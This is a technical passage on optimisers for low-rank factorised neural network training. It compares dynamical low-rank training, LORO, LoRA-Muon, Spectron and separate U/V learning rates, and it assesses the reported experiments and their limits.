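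The group also compared its method, dynamical low-rank training, with ordinary training of UVᵀ on the same digits. Averaged over ten runs, its method learned much faster. But both used a learning rate of 0.01, and ordinary training takes smaller steps when the factors U and V are smaller, so a higher rate might have helped ordinary training.

Adding momentum to this method takes some care because the directions in U and V change from step to step. Schotthöfer, Klein and Kusch (2025), in *A geometric framework for momentum-based optimizers for low-rank training*, carry the running averages over to the new directions after each change. They also warn that ordinary momentum on separate factors may not reach a low-rank optimum. This warning applies more to the path training takes than to where it can stop, because if ordinary momentum comes to rest and S has full rank, GV and GᵀU must both be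 zero, and so G − H is zero too.

The test used a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 450 epochs. Its attention layers were dense, but it had 67% fewer parameters overall than the fully dense network. Ordinary Adam applied to the low-rank factors learned faster than dense training at first but then levelled off. In the median of five runs, the new method reached a lower loss than ordinary Adam and a higher validation accuracy than the dense network. Without the adjustment to the running averages, accuracy was more than 10% lower.

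Another test used a larger vision transformer, which started from pretrained weights, was compressed by about 75% and was then trained on CIFAR-100. The new method scored 88.5%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary Adam on the factors and 90.3% for dense training. The pretrained start makes this weaker evidence about training from scratch, but the 11.7-point gap between the two compressed models, which were nearly equal in size, shows how much the optimiser can matter.

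### What LORO changes in practice

LORO, by Mo and colleagues, applies the geometric approach to language models. An exact LORO step moves W along G − H, which can raise W's rank to as much as 2r, and then uses a truncated SVD to bring the rank back to r. It computes the result from the factors, their gradients and the SVD of a 2r by 2r matrix, without building the full matrix. It then splits each singular value evenly between U and V, which leaves them balanced.

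Exact steps require a lot of computation, so LORO takes one only every 500 steps. In between, it makes ordinary Adam-style updates to the factors, with the learning rate multiplied by the rank and divided by the layer's width. More than 99% of the steps therefore don't follow the geometric direction and still depend on how the product is split between the factors.

The exact steps matter even though they are rare. In a model with 130 million parameters, training worked with an exact step every 250 or 500 steps but tended to diverge when the interval was 750 or more. The exact steps may help mainly by rebalancing the factors, since a few steps in a better direction could hardly change a whole run. Glentis and colleagues also included periodic rebalancing among the changes that improved their low-rank models. A run that rebalances the factors but never takes a geometric step would test this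 explanation.

LORO also beat ordinary low-rank training with AdamW when Janson's group tested both on its own 94-million-parameter model. Perplexity was 24.56 with LORO, 26.43 with AdamW and 21.86 with Spectron. LORO's gain over AdamW is 0.07 nats, at the lower end of the 0.07 to 0.12 nats found on C4. Since LORO still uses Adam for most steps, this gain may be closer to what better handling of the factors can achieve without Muon.

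### Muon steps that ignore the factors' scale

*LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) combines Muon with the geometric approach. Its optimiser splits the learning rate equally between the changes that come from U and those that come from V. For each factor, it cancels the effect of the other factor's size and shape, then orthogonalises the part of G that the factor can use. Despite its name, the method also works for training from scratch, without LoRA's frozen matrix.

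The rank-1 example shows the difference from Spectron. The factors (2, 0) and (1, 0) have the same product as (20, 0) and (0.1, 0). The table gives the change in three entries of W after one step with η = 0.04.

| Optimiser and factors | Used output, used input | Used output, new input | New output, used input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectron, (2, 0) and (1, 0) | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.008 |
| Spectron, (20, 0) and (0.1, 0) | −0.023 | −0.030 | −0.00015 |
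| LoRA-Muon, either pair | −0.024 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

Spectron stays within its limit of 0.04 for both pairs. But with the unequal factors, the layer learns the new output about 50 times more slowly.

Such extreme imbalance is unlikely when training starts from balanced factors. Cesista and colleagues multiplied one factor by 9 and divided the other by 9 at the start of training, then compared runs with and without rebalancing at every step. Rebalancing changed Spectron's final loss by only 0.02 and left LoRA-Muon's almost unchanged. Their version of Spectron used a slightly different formula for ρ, but the test suggests this weakness has little effect on training from scratch.

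They also compared low-rank and dense training at equal compute, using small transformers that predict the next character of Shakespeare's plays. The dense model used Muon and had two layers of width 128. Its loss averaged 1.789 over six random seeds. LoRA-Muon reached 1.776 at rank 32, a quarter of the width, but only 2.156 at rank 2, even though the rank-2 model trained for about nine times as many steps.

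The rank-32 result is a fairer comparison than AdamW against Muon, and the difference is larger than the standard errors of 0.002. It agrees with Janson's finding that low-rank networks can match dense ones at equal compute. But the dense run used only about a million characters, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

In *iMuon*, Li, Pandey and colleagues (2026) developed another version of Muon whose steps don't depend on how the factors divide the product. They proved a convergence rate that depends on the rank but not on how uneven the factors are, so their method does not need Spectron's division by the norms. Their experiments cover fine-tuning, image classification and related problems, but not training language models from scratch.

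### Separate learning rates for U and V

A simpler change is to keep Adam and give the two factors different learning rates. The rules of μP suggest why this could help. Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate η per step, so an output that sums over n inputs can change by an amount proportional to ηn. To compensate, μP makes the learning rate inversely proportional to n.

In a low-rank layer, Vᵀ takes n inputs and U takes r. If the r intermediate values are about as large as the layer's inputs, U's learning rate needs to be n/r times V's, or four times V's when the rank is a quarter of the input dimension. With one shared rate, either U changes too slowly or V changes too fast, and the mismatch grows as the rank falls.

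For the initial weights, the corresponding rule is the common one mentioned earlier, with variances of 1/n for V and 1/r for U.

Janson and colleagues cite *Compute Better Spent* (2024), in which Qiu and colleagues used μP to derive scaling laws for structured layers. Those layers did well against dense ones, which supports tuning the learning rate to each layer's structure, but we can't tell from this how much of the gap such tuning would close in a plain low-rank language model.

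Janson's group tried many learning rates for the AdamW baseline but mentions no separate ones for U and V. Tuning these separately might reduce Spectron's lead over AdamW.

The group also reports that Spectron trains stably at a learning rate of 0.01, where AdamW diverges, but the two optimisers take steps of very different sizes at that rate. AdamW can change every weight by about 0.01 per step. A typical entry of an orthogonalised matrix with 768 rows is 0.036, so Spectron changes a typical weight by less than 0.0004, even before it divides by the norms.

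Orthogonalised steps may reduce the need for separate learning rates, because they fix the spectral norm of each factor's update regardless of the factor's dimensions. In the Shakespeare experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA-Muon was 0.1 at every rank from 2 to 32, the same as for dense Muon, and it did not change when Cesista and colleagues varied the width or depth. Neighbouring rates in the search differed by a factor of about 1.8, so it could have missed smaller shifts.
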